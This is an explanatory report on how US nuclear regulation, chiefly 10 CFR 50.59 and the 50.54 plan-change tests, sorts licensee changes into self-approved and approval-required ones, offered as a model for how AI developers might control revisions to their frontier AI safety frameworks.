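# Change control in licensed safety-critical industries as a model for revising AI safety frameworks

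## What change control is and why it needs an approved baseline

Change control is the set of rules for who may alter an approved plant, product or activity, what analysis must come first, and who must approve the change. Most industries where firms need official permission to do something dangerous have a version of it, including nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices.

When a regulator approves a reactor or an airliner, it approves a description made up of drawings, calculations, operating procedures, and commitments on staffing and inspection. Change control is needed because this description fits the real thing on the day of approval but can stop fitting later. Pumps wear out after their maker has gone out of business, operators find a better order for the steps in a procedure, and somebody discovers that a material ages faster than the designers assumed. Most US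 reactors have already run for more than forty years, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), and a plant of that age is very unlikely to still match, part for part, the one the regulator first reviewed.

In licensed industries, a firm may make a change on its own authority if the change passes a defined test. Otherwise it must ask the regulator first. If every change needed advance approval, the regulator's staff would spend their days on gaskets and typing errors, and repairs that make the plant safer would wait in the same queue. But the approval would soon no longer match the plant if the firm could change anything it liked once it had a licence. US reactor operators have worked under a rule of this kind since 1962. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives that history in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice with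 which it published a thorough rewrite of the rule. The current text is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, known to engineers as 10 CFR 50.59.

### From proposal to inspection

The details vary between industries, but the steps follow much the same order, which is easiest to show with a hypothetical example from a nuclear plant.

Change control starts from the safety basis, the documents and analyses the regulator relied on when it gave its approval. For a US reactor, the central document is the safety analysis report, which describes the plant's design and analyses the accidents it must withstand. Suppose the report says a valve closes within ten seconds of a pipe break, and the calculation of how much radioactivity would escape in that accident assumes that closing time. The licensee, the firm that holds the licence, wants to replace the old valve with a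 new model that takes twelve seconds to close.

The first step is screening, a short check of whether the proposal could affect the safety basis at all. Repainting the valve could not, but adding two seconds to its closing time could, because the accident analysis relies on that time. The NRC's draft of the 1999 rule treated additions to a plant as changes, and commenters objected that even trivial additions would then need a full analysis. Under the definition now in force, a modification, addition or removal counts as a change only if it affects a design function, the method of performing or controlling that function, or an evaluation demonstrating that the plant will accomplish it. This saves a great deal of paperwork, but it makes a quick first judgement more important, since a proposal that an engineer wrongly screens out never gets a closer review.

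The closer look is the evaluation, a written analysis of whether the change needs prior approval, meaning the regulator's consent before the change takes effect. The licensee's engineers check the change against a list of criteria, which for a reactor number eight and cover such things as the frequency and consequences of accidents. For example, they determine whether the slower valve would raise the calculated release of radioactivity by more than a minimal amount. This is a separate question from whether the new valve is safe, but people have often confused the two. Until 1999 the rule's name for a change that needed approval was an "unreviewed safety question", and the NRC dropped the term because it had led to this confusion. A licensee can be right that its new valve is an improvement and still need approval, because the improvement takes the plant outside what the regulator has reviewed.

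If the change meets none of the criteria, the licensee may go ahead with it as a self-approved change. The licensee fits the valve, keeps the written evaluation on file and tells the regulator afterwards. US reactor licensees must send the regulator a brief description of such changes, with a summary of each evaluation, at least every 24 months. They must keep records of changes to the plant itself until the licence ends.

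If the change meets any one of the criteria, the licensee must apply for prior approval, which for a reactor takes the form of a licence amendment. Large modifications can take months or years to install, so commenters on the 1999 rule asked which steps had to wait for approval. The NRC accepted that a licensee may begin work while it waits, provided that the installation and testing do not themselves require approval, but it may not put the new equipment into use until the approval arrives. The licensee bears the risk that the NRC will refuse and leave it with equipment it cannot use.

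In the last step, inspectors read a sample of the firm's screenings and evaluations and judge whether it sorted its changes correctly. They have good reason to check, because the firm does the sorting itself and asking for approval brings delay, fees and the chance of a refusal, all of which give it an incentive to decide that a change doesn't need approval. For changes that the regulator never sees in advance, the check is only as good as the records, which have to let someone who wasn't involved reconstruct the reasoning years later.

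### Why the baseline comes first

All eight reactor criteria require comparing a proposed change with the safety analysis report. For example, a licensee has to consider whether an accident would become more frequent than the report assumed, or whether a malfunction could have a result the report does not cover. Without the report, engineers could still discuss whether the twelve-second valve is good, but they could not work out whether fitting it needs approval.

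A baseline has to be specific enough that two competent engineers, comparing the same proposal with it, would usually agree on whether the proposal complies. For example, it should require a valve to close "within ten seconds" rather than "promptly", because twelve seconds is also prompt, and someone under pressure to restart the plant would say the same of thirty.

Everyone also has to know which version of the baseline is current. Reactor licensees update the safety analysis report at intervals, and a plant can change a good deal between updates. The rule therefore treats the report as if it already included the changes that came out of evaluations and licence amendments since the last update. Once the new valve is in, an engineer who proposes a slower pump has to compare it with a plant whose valve takes twelve seconds. However, a baseline that moves with every permitted change cannot,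 by itself, show how much the plant has changed since the regulator first reviewed it. The NRC has been strict about versions even where nothing technical was at stake. When it abolished the phrase "unreviewed safety question", the phrase remained in many plants' technical specifications, the operating limits that form part of the licence. The NRC considered letting licensees correct the wording themselves but decided against it, partly because its own official copy would still have contained the old phrase.

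The last requirement is that somebody must have accepted the baseline. A test for changes can show, at best, that the plant is about as safe after the change as before. Whether it was safe enough before is a separate judgement, which in a licensed industry the regulator made when it granted the licence. The NRC describes the intent of 10 CFR 50.59 as permitting changes that "maintain acceptable levels of safety as documented in the SAR" (safety analysis report). The comparison can show that a level of safety is maintained, but the licensing review is what established that the level was acceptable. A firm that applied the same eight criteria to a safety report nobody had ever reviewed might therefore preserve a bad design. US chemical plants are a partial exception worth studying, because their owners must control changes against a baseline that no regulator has approved.

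The document or design that serves as the baseline depends on the product:

- For a US power reactor, it is the safety analysis report, as updated.
- For an aircraft, it is the type design: the drawings, specifications and other data that define the model the authority certified.
- For a drug, it is the approved marketing application, which covers the manufacturing process and the labelling as well as the molecule.
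- For a medical device, it is the version that the regulator last cleared or approved, as the maker's submission described it.

### Equipment, promises and methods

Change control applies to physical changes, such as replacing a valve, and to changes in the safety basis, which a licensee can make without altering any equipment.

A licensee can change its plans and promises. Suppose it has promised in its quality programme that inspectors from outside the installation crew will check all work on safety valves, and it now wants the crew to check its own work. The accident calculations contain no figure for who does the checking, so criteria about accident frequency and consequences are hard to apply. US nuclear regulation applies a different test to such plans, which is whether the change lowers what the licensee has promised. The Code of Federal Regulations allows for this separate test, since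 10 CFR 50.59 does not apply where another regulation sets more specific criteria for a change.

A licensee can also change the method by which it judges safety. Suppose the existing calculation shows that the twelve-second valve would increase the release of radioactivity by more than the permitted amount. The licensee's analysts then switch to a newer computer model, which gives a low enough release for the same accident that the valve passes. The new model may well be better, since older ones were often deliberately pessimistic. Still, the extra two seconds became acceptable only because the method changed, and if the licensee could change methods freely, the other criteria would constrain it very little.

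For this reason, a reactor licensee needs prior approval to depart from the method described in the safety analysis report, even if nothing else about the change requires it. The licensee may adjust elements of a method without asking the NRC if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", where conservative means erring on the pessimistic side. It may switch to a different method only if the NRC has already approved that method for the intended application. The 1999 revision also spelled out that changes to the analyses behind a plant need evaluation, just as changes to its hardware do. Nuclear News reported that in July 2026 the NRC proposed letting licensees make some method changes that had previously needed its review, provided they adopt an acceptable programme for verifying and validating their methods.

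### AI safety frameworks

Developers of the most capable AI models now publish documents that in some respects look like a safety basis. An AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards they require. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, identifies twelve companies with such a policy. Most of the policies are built around capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For models at that level, the company plans safeguards that include filters on the model's use, access controls,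 and security measures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that Astra was the first model the company had placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for it.

The companies write these frameworks themselves and can revise them, and all twelve that METR examined provide for updates. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework" and a "living document", and issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting a trust that the company set up. A revision can change even the central promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation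 GovAI, recounts that Anthropic committed in the first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The current version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but does not commit to following alone. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework as its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it. There can be good reasons for that, since most of the document dates from 2023 and people have learned a lot about these models since. But an outsider who knows only that a developer has revised its framework cannot tell whether it has strengthened a safeguard, withdrawn a promise or changed the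 standard it measures against.

In the licensed industries, a firm that wants to make such a change must classify it, record its reasons and, in some cases, wait for consent. Could a similar test separate the revisions an AI developer may reasonably make alone from those that should wait for someone else's agreement? What would the test have to contain, and could it work where no regulator has approved the framework?

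## US power reactors: the 10 CFR 50.59 test

Under 10 CFR 50.59, a US reactor licensee may make a change on its own authority if the change does not require a change to the technical specifications in its licence and does not meet any of the rule's eight criteria. Otherwise, it needs a licence amendment.

### What the rule covers

The rule applies to the plant and its procedures as the safety analysis report describes them, and to tests or experiments that the report does not describe. The Code of Federal Regulations defines the plant's description to include the equipment, its required performance, and the calculations showing that it will meet those requirements. Procedures include the operator actions and response times assumed in the report. If an accident analysis is based on an operator starting a pump within ten minutes, a licensee that allows twenty is changing a procedure, even if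 the pump itself stays the same. A test needs evaluation if it would run equipment outside its design limits or in a way that conflicts with the report's analyses.

The report's scope is not always obvious. According to the NRC's inspection manual for this rule (2021), documents that the report explicitly incorporates count as part of it, but documents that it merely lists do not. Equipment can fall under the rule even if the report doesn't mention it. For example, a report may describe a pump and the flow it must deliver but not the pump's bearings. A licensee that changes the bearings still has to work out whether the pump will deliver that flow. The NRC warns its inspectors that a word search of the report can miss effects like this.

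### The eight criteria

A licensee needs prior approval if a change would do any of the following:

1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report analyses;
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions;
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident that the report analyses;
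4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident from any in the report;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any in the report;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
8. depart from the method of evaluation that the report describes.

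The first four criteria cover changes that make known accidents and malfunctions more frequent or increase their consequences, meaning the radiation dose to people outside the plant and workers inside it. Safety analysis reports sort accidents into frequency classes, such as those likely to happen once in the life of the plant and those unlikely to happen at all. A change that moves an accident into a more frequent class needs approval. Because the classes are wide, a change that keeps an accident in the same class can still need approval.

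To judge whether a change makes a malfunction more likely, the NRC mostly checks whether the equipment still meets its engineering requirements. A licensee can usually replace a motor-driven valve with an air-driven one if the new valve meets the same standards. But if a change pushes the stress in a pipe above what the engineering code allows, or removes a backup that the licensee had committed to keep, the NRC treats the increase in likelihood as more than minimal without asking for a probability estimate. In *Proposed Final Rule* (1999), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the NRC, agreed that a licensee should need approval to remove a backup. But it disagreed that removing one always makes a malfunction much more likely, and objected to deciding a question of probability in advance.

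Under the criterion for new types of accident, a licensee needs an amendment only if someone could reasonably conclude that the change creates such an accident. The licensee does not have to prove that none is possible. A new cause of an accident already in the report does not count as a new type, although it may make that accident more frequent. Nor does a break in a small new pipe, if the report already analyses a worse break in a larger pipe in the same area. The NRC suggests that inspectors ask whether the accident would be in the report if it were written today. A malfunction meets its criterion only if the result is new. A new cause alone is not enough, though it may make the malfunction more likely.

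The barriers in an operating reactor are generally the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the reactor's cooling system, and the containment. Designers set design limits for each, on pressure for example, well short of the point of failure. The test makes no allowance for minimal changes to these limits. Even tightening one needs approval, because the NRC considers any alteration a fundamental change to the design.

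This criterion still leaves a licensee considerable freedom with the equipment that protects the barriers. In one of the NRC's examples, a plant's backup feedwater pumps can deliver only 500 gallons a minute, not the 700 stated in the safety analysis report. The licensee repeats the accident analyses by the same method and finds that 500 is enough to keep every barrier within its limits, so it may keep the weaker pumps and correct the report without a license amendment. The advisory committee wanted a stricter criterion that would also cover changes bringing a barrier's failure point closer to its limit. Its example was a vent that lets operators open the containment before it reaches its failure pressure. The current rule does not include the committee's wording.

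The criterion on methods can apply to a single assumption. Suppose a report assumes 0.5% damping when it calculates how an earthquake would shake the pipes, and the licensee wants to assume 2%. The licensee needs NRC approval because the calculated stresses would fall without any change to the pipes. It can make the change without approval only if the NRC has already approved a method that uses the higher figure and the licensee adopts all of that method's assumptions. Replacing an instrument with a more accurate one falls under the other seven criteria instead, because the new instrument's accuracy is a fact about the plant that the licensee can feed into the existing method. The committee was concerned that the wording might forbid any departure from a method and asked the NRC to permit "a minimal departure", but the NRC kept its wording.

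### Industry guidance and linked changes

Most of the practical detail comes from guidelines that the industry wrote and the NRC endorsed. NRC staff found the process in a 1989 industry document generally sound but could not endorse the document, partly because its treatment of increases in probability and consequences did not match the rule (NRC, 1997). After the rule's 1999 revision, the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, prepared a new version, NEI 96-07, Revision 1. The final draft is *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000). The NRC endorsed the finished version that November in *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000), which is number 1.187 in its series of regulatory guides. Licensees may use other methods, which the NRC judges case by case. Before relying on an example in the guidelines, they must check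 that it fits their own plant.

Under the guidelines, engineers first establish that a proposal is safe and works, then ask whether it needs a license amendment. They start this second step with an applicability check, to see whether a more specific regulation, such as the one for security plans, governs the change. Ordinary maintenance also falls outside the rule if the plant will return to its designed condition afterwards. But the NRC points out that leaving a component out of service for a long time has much the same effect as removing it.

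The engineers next screen the change. If it has any adverse effect, however small, on a design function that the report describes, it goes on to a full evaluation, even if it also has good effects. The engineers do not ask whether the harm is more than minimal until that evaluation.

A large project may contain dozens of changes. Some commenters on the 1999 rule wanted to evaluate together all changes planned as part of a single project to restore, maintain or improve the plant. Under the guidelines, however, engineers must evaluate each change separately unless the changes depend on each other and are "not separable for functional reasons".

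Suppose that during one shutdown a licensee installs a slower valve, which would raise the dose from an accident, and better filters, which would lower it. If the valve works without the filters, the licensee cannot count the filters' benefit to avoid seeking NRC approval for the valve. But if the new valve cannot move without a new motor, the valve and motor count as one change. A licensee also cannot offset one criterion against another, so a change that makes an accident less harmful but noticeably more frequent still needs approval.

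When the evaluation finds that no amendment is necessary, the licensee keeps the evaluation on file and includes the change in its 24-month report to the NRC. It must keep records of tests and of changes to procedures for five years, and records of changes to the plant itself for longer. For a plant with a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, the report is due every six months until the NRC finds that the completed plant meets its acceptance criteria.

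### Why the NRC began to allow minimal increases

Before 1999, a change counted as an "unreviewed safety question", and so needed approval, if the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction "may be increased". It also counted if it might create a new type of accident or malfunction, or if it reduced the margin of safety behind any technical specification. Read literally, this required a license amendment for any increase, or even a possible one, but the industry's guidelines had allowed licensees to disregard negligible increases. The disagreement became acute in 1996, during the NRC's investigation of the Millstone plant in Connecticut. In March 1998, the commissioners told their staff to write a rule that allowed minimal increases.

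The Nuclear Energy Institute argued that the old test wasted effort because licensees had to prepare amendment requests, and the NRC had to review them, for many changes that had little or no effect on the plant. It also said that some licensees dropped improvements when they learned that they would need an amendment, but it did not say how many. The institute represents the companies that had to prepare these requests. Still, the problem is plausible, because a test that counts every increase will also require amendments for changes that do far more good than harm.

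The NRC justified allowing very small increases in frequency or dose by pointing to how it had originally licensed the plants. Its reviewers had sorted accidents into broad frequency classes, had generally assumed that equipment would fail rather than estimating how often, and had set dose limits cautiously. A very small increase in frequency or dose would therefore not have changed their decision to grant the licence. This is a good argument for tolerating small increases, but it does not establish how small they have to be.

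### How much is minimal

The NRC gave a formula for radiation dose. A licensee may raise the calculated dose from an accident by up to 10% of the gap between the current figure and the regulatory limit:

permitted rise = 0.1 × (regulatory limit − current calculated dose)

Suppose the calculated dose is 10 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the limit is 25. The gap is 15 rem, so the permitted rise is 1.5, and the licensee may go up to 11.5 without approval. To proceed without approval, the licensee must also stay within any acceptance value given for that accident in the NRC's Standard Review Plan, the handbook its staff use to review safety analysis reports. These values are often well below the regulatory limit. If the value for this accident were 11 rem, the licensee could go only to 11 without approval.

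The NRC illustrates the formula with five cases, which its inspection manual reproduces. All doses are in rem.

| Accident | Dose before | Dose after | Regulatory limit | 10% of the gap | Review plan value | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel handling accident | 50 | 70 | 300 | 25 | 75 | No |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 25 | 29 | 300 | 27.5 | 30 | No |
| Fuel handling accident | 25 | 65 | 300 | 27.5 | 75 | Yes |
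| Loss of coolant, control room staff | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.1 | not given | Yes |
| Fuel handling accident | 77 | 77.1 | not given | not given | 75 | No |

In the tube rupture case, the formula alone would have allowed the dose to rise to 52.5 rem, but the review plan's value limits it to 30. The plant in the last row is already above the review plan's value. It may add 0.1 rem without approval only because the NRC considers a difference that small to be within the error of the calculation, and it would need approval at 77.2 rem.

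The formula allows the smallest increases where the dose is already close to the limit. If control room staff might already receive 4 rem out of a permitted 5, it allows very little more. Where the dose is far below the limit, a "minimal" increase can be large relative to the original dose, as in the first row, which shows a 40% rise.

The rule sets no number for the likelihood of a malfunction, and a licensee does not have to calculate one. If it does, the endorsed guidelines require approval for a change that more than doubles the likelihood that a component malfunctions. This limit applies only to the component, so a change within it still needs approval if it makes an accident noticeably more frequent.

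The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended issuing the 1999 rule, but it said the choice of 10% for dose "lacks sufficient justification", even though the NRC's staff and the industry had both agreed to it. It asked the NRC to explain why 10% was the right figure and how it would keep frequent use of the allowance from reducing safety margins. The members were divided. Some thought the cap in the review plan was enough protection, and some thought the worry about the exact percentage was "overwrought".

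One member, Graham Wallis, went further in comments of his own. He pointed out that the licensees had asked only to disregard negligible increases, and that "minimal" would give them more freedom than that. He also complained that nobody had defined "minimal" for malfunctions. It could mean 1% or 10%, or even 1,000% for a part that hardly matters to safety. His deeper objection was that engineers had originally stayed well away from the limits because they were unsure of their predictions. Using up part of that margin makes sense only if the predictions have become more certain, and Wallis knew of no argument that they had.

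The cap answers part of this objection because it usually limits the calculated dose to a value the NRC already accepts in its reviews. But it doesn't justify choosing 10% over 5% or 20%. The 10% figure is best understood as a convention that both sides could apply, and it made the dose test much more predictable than the tests for frequency and malfunction.

### Software

Digital upgrades are hard to fit into this scheme. Plants have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, but software does not wear out the way they do. It fails when a combination of conditions exposes a mistake that was there from the start, and engineers have no generally accepted way to calculate how often that will happen. A licensee that replaces an analogue controller with a digital one therefore cannot use the factor of two to show that the replacement is acceptable.

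A software upgrade can also defeat backups. A plant may have two separate controllers in case one fails, but if both run the same program, a single error could stop them at once. If the safety analysis report covers only the loss of one controller, the upgrade creates the possibility of a malfunction with a result the report didn't evaluate. A licensee can create the same problem by moving two separate functions onto one computer.

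Because the test for malfunctions is qualitative, a licensee can still make its case without a numerical estimate. The NRC explained how in a 2018 supplement to its guidance on digital upgrades. Engineers look at whether the design has features that prevent or limit failures, how carefully the developers wrote and tested the software, and how the same product has performed in similar use. They then judge whether the likelihood of failure is "sufficiently low". This means that failure is much less likely than the single equipment failures covered in the safety analysis report, and about as likely as events the report leaves out, such as maintenance errors that disable several backups at once. If the likelihood is sufficiently low, the licensee may be able to make the upgrade without prior NRC approval. Otherwise, it has to assume that the software fails and determine whether the report already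 covers the result.

This gives licensees a workable route for modest upgrades, though the NRC did not intend the supplement for replacements of the main systems that shut down the reactor. But the outcome depends much more on professional judgement than in the dose examples. Two competent engineers could look at the same test records and operating history and disagree about whether a failure is sufficiently unlikely, and no calculation would settle it.

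### The changes proposed in 2026

In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. In July 2026, the NRC published a proposal of about 550 pages, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which would loosen the 50.59 rule in two ways. One is the change mentioned earlier, which would let licensees adopt some new methods without approval. The NRC justifies this change by saying that under the current rule, a licensee can need an amendment simply because it has started using a better tool. In effect, the NRC would review the licensee's process for establishing that models are credible, and would no longer have to review each of these method changes.

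The other change would let licensees use probabilistic risk assessment to show that an increase in the frequency of an accident or the likelihood of a malfunction is minimal. The assessment combines many possible sequences of failures into an overall estimate, such as how often the reactor core would be damaged. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) gives the proposed limits. A change would have to add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year to the frequency of core damage (one additional event in two million reactor-years) and less than a tenth of that to the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity. The plant's total would have to stay below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for a large early release, and the licensee would still have to keep adequate safety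 margins and layers of protection.

This would reverse a 1999 decision. Commenters had also suggested limits on core damage frequency then, and the NRC refused, partly because 10 CFR 50.59 deals with the accidents a plant is designed to withstand, while core damage frequency also includes more severe ones. Inspectors currently have to check that licensees have not based an evaluation on such limits. Core damage frequency can also stay the same when a change makes an accident less frequent but a piece of safety equipment less reliable. Such a change now needs approval if the loss of reliability is more than minimal, but under the proposal it could go ahead without approval.

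The case for the new approach is that risk assessment has matured since 1999 and measures what people ultimately care about better than a component-by-component test does. The committee supported the proposal at a high level and considered this use of risk figures consistent with decades of NRC practice, but it raised questions about the quality of each plant's risk assessment and how later updates would affect the comparison. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026), the new approach would be optional, and the NRC intends it to supplement the existing safety analysis rather than replace it.

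Comments on the proposal closed on 31 August 2026. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* lists 23 November 2026 as the last date in the rule's schedule, but in July the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commissioners to review the final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. The rule was not yet final in late October, when gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that a separate rule was the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the executive order. That rule lets applicants for reactor licences use test data from government demonstration programmes.

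## Nuclear quality, security and emergency plans: tests for reduced commitments

The eight criteria in 10 CFR 50.59 suit pumps, pipes and calculations. A reactor licensee also works under plans that describe what people will do, such as who inspects whose work, how many guards are on duty, and how soon extra staff reach the plant after an accident. The licensee needs approval for any change that would reduce its commitments in one of these plans or make the plan less effective.

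The tests are in 10 CFR 50.54, a list of licence conditions. Paragraph (a) covers quality assurance, paragraph (p) security, and paragraph (q) emergency plans. Under all three, the licensee judges its own change first. Another condition in the list forbids a licensee to cut the scope of its operator retraining programme without authorisation.

| Document | The licensee needs approval if the change would | How the NRC approves | When the licensee reports a self-approved change |
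|---|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance programme | "reduce the commitments" that the NRC accepted | By letter, or by letting 60 days pass | With the periodic update of the safety analysis report |
| Security plans | "decrease the effectiveness" of the plan | Licence amendment | Within two months of the change |
| Emergency plan | reduce the licensee's capability to perform an emergency planning function | Licence amendment | Within 30 days of the change taking effect |

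### Quality assurance programmes

A quality assurance programme sets out how a licensee makes sure that its staff and suppliers do safety work properly. The NRC lets a licensee change the programme without approval "provided the change does not reduce the commitments in the program description". The licensee in the earlier example, which promised independent checks on safety valves and now wants the installation crew to check its own work, would be reducing a commitment. It would need approval even if it could show that the crew never made mistakes.

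A strict reading of such a test would count almost any edit that shortened the document as a reduced commitment. The rule therefore exempts spelling corrections, clarifications and administrative improvements, along with six other kinds of change. Three of the six allow the licensee to use general job titles in place of specific ones, simplify its organisation charts, and delete text that repeats a standard or NRC guide it already follows. A fourth allows it to reorganise its departments, as long as the people who check quality keep enough authority and enough independence from cost and schedule.

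The other two exemptions allow substantive changes. A licensee may adopt a newer quality standard that the NRC has approved. It may also adopt an exception that the NRC approved in a safety evaluation, if the reasons for that approval also apply to its own plant. A newer standard can require less than the old one, so a licensee can reduce some commitments this way without a new review. The 50.59 rule has a similar exemption for methods that the NRC has already approved.

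For a real reduction, the licensee must send the NRC every affected page, with a letter identifying the change and the reason for it. The letter must also explain why the revised programme would still satisfy the NRC's quality criteria and the commitments the NRC previously accepted. If the NRC has not sent an acceptance within 60 days, the change is treated as accepted. This spares the licensee an open-ended wait, but it also means that a reduction could take effect because NRC staff were too busy to respond in time.

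### Security plans

Paragraph (p) applies to the plans for physical security, cyber security and guard training, and to most of the contingency plan for responding to threats. The licensee needs a licence amendment for any change that would decrease a plan's effectiveness. It may make other changes without an amendment if it keeps a record of them for three years and reports each within two months.

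The paragraph does not define a decrease in effectiveness. Suppose a licensee wants to replace an hourly foot patrol with cameras. The cameras would watch the fence continuously, but they couldn't stop an intruder as a guard could. Whether the change makes the plan less effective depends on which attack the analyst has in mind, and the licensee's own staff make that judgement first.

Licensees must protect the sensitive parts of their security arrangements from disclosure, so outsiders can do little to check them. The rule partly compensates by requiring internal review. People who neither manage nor carry out the security programme must review the contingency plan, either every 12 months or when performance indicators and changes at the plant make it necessary. In the second case, they must finish within 12 months of any change that could harm security, and they must cover the whole plan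 at least every 24 months. The review includes a test of the safeguards systems and an audit of the local police's commitments. Reports go to plant and corporate management and stay available to inspectors for three years.

### Emergency plans

The test for emergency plans is the most fully worked out. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, defines a reduction in effectiveness as a change that results in "reducing the licensee's capability to perform an emergency planning function". A function is a capability or resource needed to prepare for or respond to a radiological emergency. The test is therefore mainly about what the licensee could do in an accident, and much less about how many commitments the plan contains.

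A licensee may change its emergency plan without approval only if it "performs and retains an analysis" showing that the change does not reduce the plan's effectiveness and that the changed plan still meets the NRC's requirements. It keeps its record of the change for three years and sends the NRC a summary of the analysis within 30 days.

The two conditions are separate, so a plan can become less effective and still meet the requirements. The rule provides for this by requiring a licensee that applies for approval of a reduction to explain why the revised plan would still meet them. The licensee decides whether a change makes the plan less effective, and if it does, the NRC decides whether the revised plan is acceptable.

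Regulatory Guide 1.219 describes one acceptable way to apply the test. The NRC announced the guide in *Making Changes to Emergency Plans for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2011) and a revised version in *Guidance on Making Changes to Emergency Plans for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016). The guide links each planning standard to the functions a licensee must be able to perform. For staffing, these include having people on shift who can begin the response and bringing in more people in time to help them.

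A hypothetical emergency plan promises two additional radiation specialists at the plant within 60 minutes of an alert. The licensee wants to allow 90 minutes because many of its specialists now live further away. Timely arrival is part of the function, and for half an hour the people on shift would have to take readings and estimate doses without help they could previously count on. This reduces the plan's effectiveness, so the licensee must apply for an amendment. It might argue in its application that new fixed monitors already take most of the readings, and the NRC might well agree that 90 minutes is enough. But the licensee can't make the change without approval just because it considers 90 minutes adequate.

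Removing a post is less clear-cut. Suppose the plan includes a communicator whose only job is to telephone state and county officials. If the licensee gave those calls to the engineer who estimates doses, it would need approval, because one person would have to do two urgent jobs in the same few minutes and at least one job would probably suffer. If it installed an automatic system that reached the same officials just as quickly and reliably, and that the shift supervisor could start without neglecting other duties, its analysis could show that it had lost no capability. It could then remove the post without approval. An inspector who disagreed would have to find a weakness in that analysis, such as no backup for a failed telephone network.

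The NRC's July 2026 proposal would narrow the test by requiring licensees to look for a reduction in effectiveness only when a change involves "risk-significant" planning standards. These cover classifying an emergency, notifying officials, assessing the release, protecting the public, and providing adequate staffing and facilities, so both staffing examples would still need the full analysis. For the remaining standards, presumably including the one on planning for recovery after an accident, a licensee would only have to confirm that the plan still met the regulations, and could drop any commitment that went beyond them.

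### Departing from the licence in an emergency

All of these procedures require time to write an analysis. Paragraph (x) covers emergencies that leave no time for one. It allows a licensee to take reasonable action that departs from a licence condition or technical specification, but only if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent".

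For example, a fire might spread through the power cables of a pump that the technical specifications require to stay available. If the operators see no other way to keep the fire from reaching equipment that cools the reactor, they may cut the pump's power. Protecting the company's investment in the pump would not justify departing from the specifications.

A licensed senior operator must approve the action beforehand, though a certified fuel handler may do so instead if the plant has permanently shut down. No executive needs to sign it. The licensee must then notify the NRC, within an hour if it has departed from the technical specifications. A similar NRC rule covers national security emergencies, but a law or presidential order must establish the emergency, and the national command authority must convey the need for the action through the Commission.

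Paragraph (x) allows an action but does not change the safety basis. Once the fire is out, the pump must be available again, and a licensee that wants to remove that requirement permanently must apply for an amendment.

### Promises outside the licence

Licensees make many other promises to the NRC that never become part of the licence or any controlled plan. After an unplanned shutdown, a licensee might write that it will train its operators on the failed system every year. The industry calls this a regulatory commitment, meaning an explicit written statement to the NRC that the licensee will take a specific action it has agreed to or volunteered.

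The Nuclear Energy Institute wrote the guidelines for handling these promises, NEI 99-04 (1999), and the NRC accepted them the following year. Licensees typically log each commitment in a database and mark the step in the plant procedure that carries it out. If the step weren't marked, an engineer revising the procedure ten years later could delete the annual training without knowing that the licensee had promised it.

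A licensee that wants to change a commitment first checks whether another rule, such as 50.59 or 50.54, already governs the change. If none does, it considers whether the change could make safety equipment less able to work, or staff less able to keep it working. The licensee must discuss any change that is significant to safety with the NRC and get any necessary approval. It also checks whether it made the commitment in order to comply with a regulation, because the regulation would still apply if it dropped the commitment.

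For the remaining commitments, whether the licensee has to tell the NRC about a change depends mostly on whether the NRC relied on the commitment. The licensee has to report the change if the NRC cited the commitment when approving something, or had asked for it in a formal request to licensees. If the licensee hasn't yet done what it promised, it reports the change before the original deadline; otherwise, it includes the change in a periodic report. It can change many minor commitments with only an internal record.

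These commitments are only weakly binding in law. Breaking one is not in itself a violation, although the NRC can issue a notice of deviation and ask the licensee to explain. They carry more weight in practice, because the NRC can turn a commitment it cares about into a requirement, either by making it a condition of a licence amendment or by imposing it by order. It can also demand sworn written statements to help it decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. The pressure to keep commitments comes from these powers rather than from the guidelines. A licensee that casually dropped its commitments would risk getting them back as licence conditions, which are much harder to change.

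### When a better plan promises less

Changes in commitments are easier to judge than changes in risk. Two people can read the old and new quality programmes side by side and usually agree on whether the new one still requires inspectors from outside the crew that did the work. They don't need a model of how often crews overlook their own mistakes, which would be hard to build and easy to adjust until it gave the desired answer.

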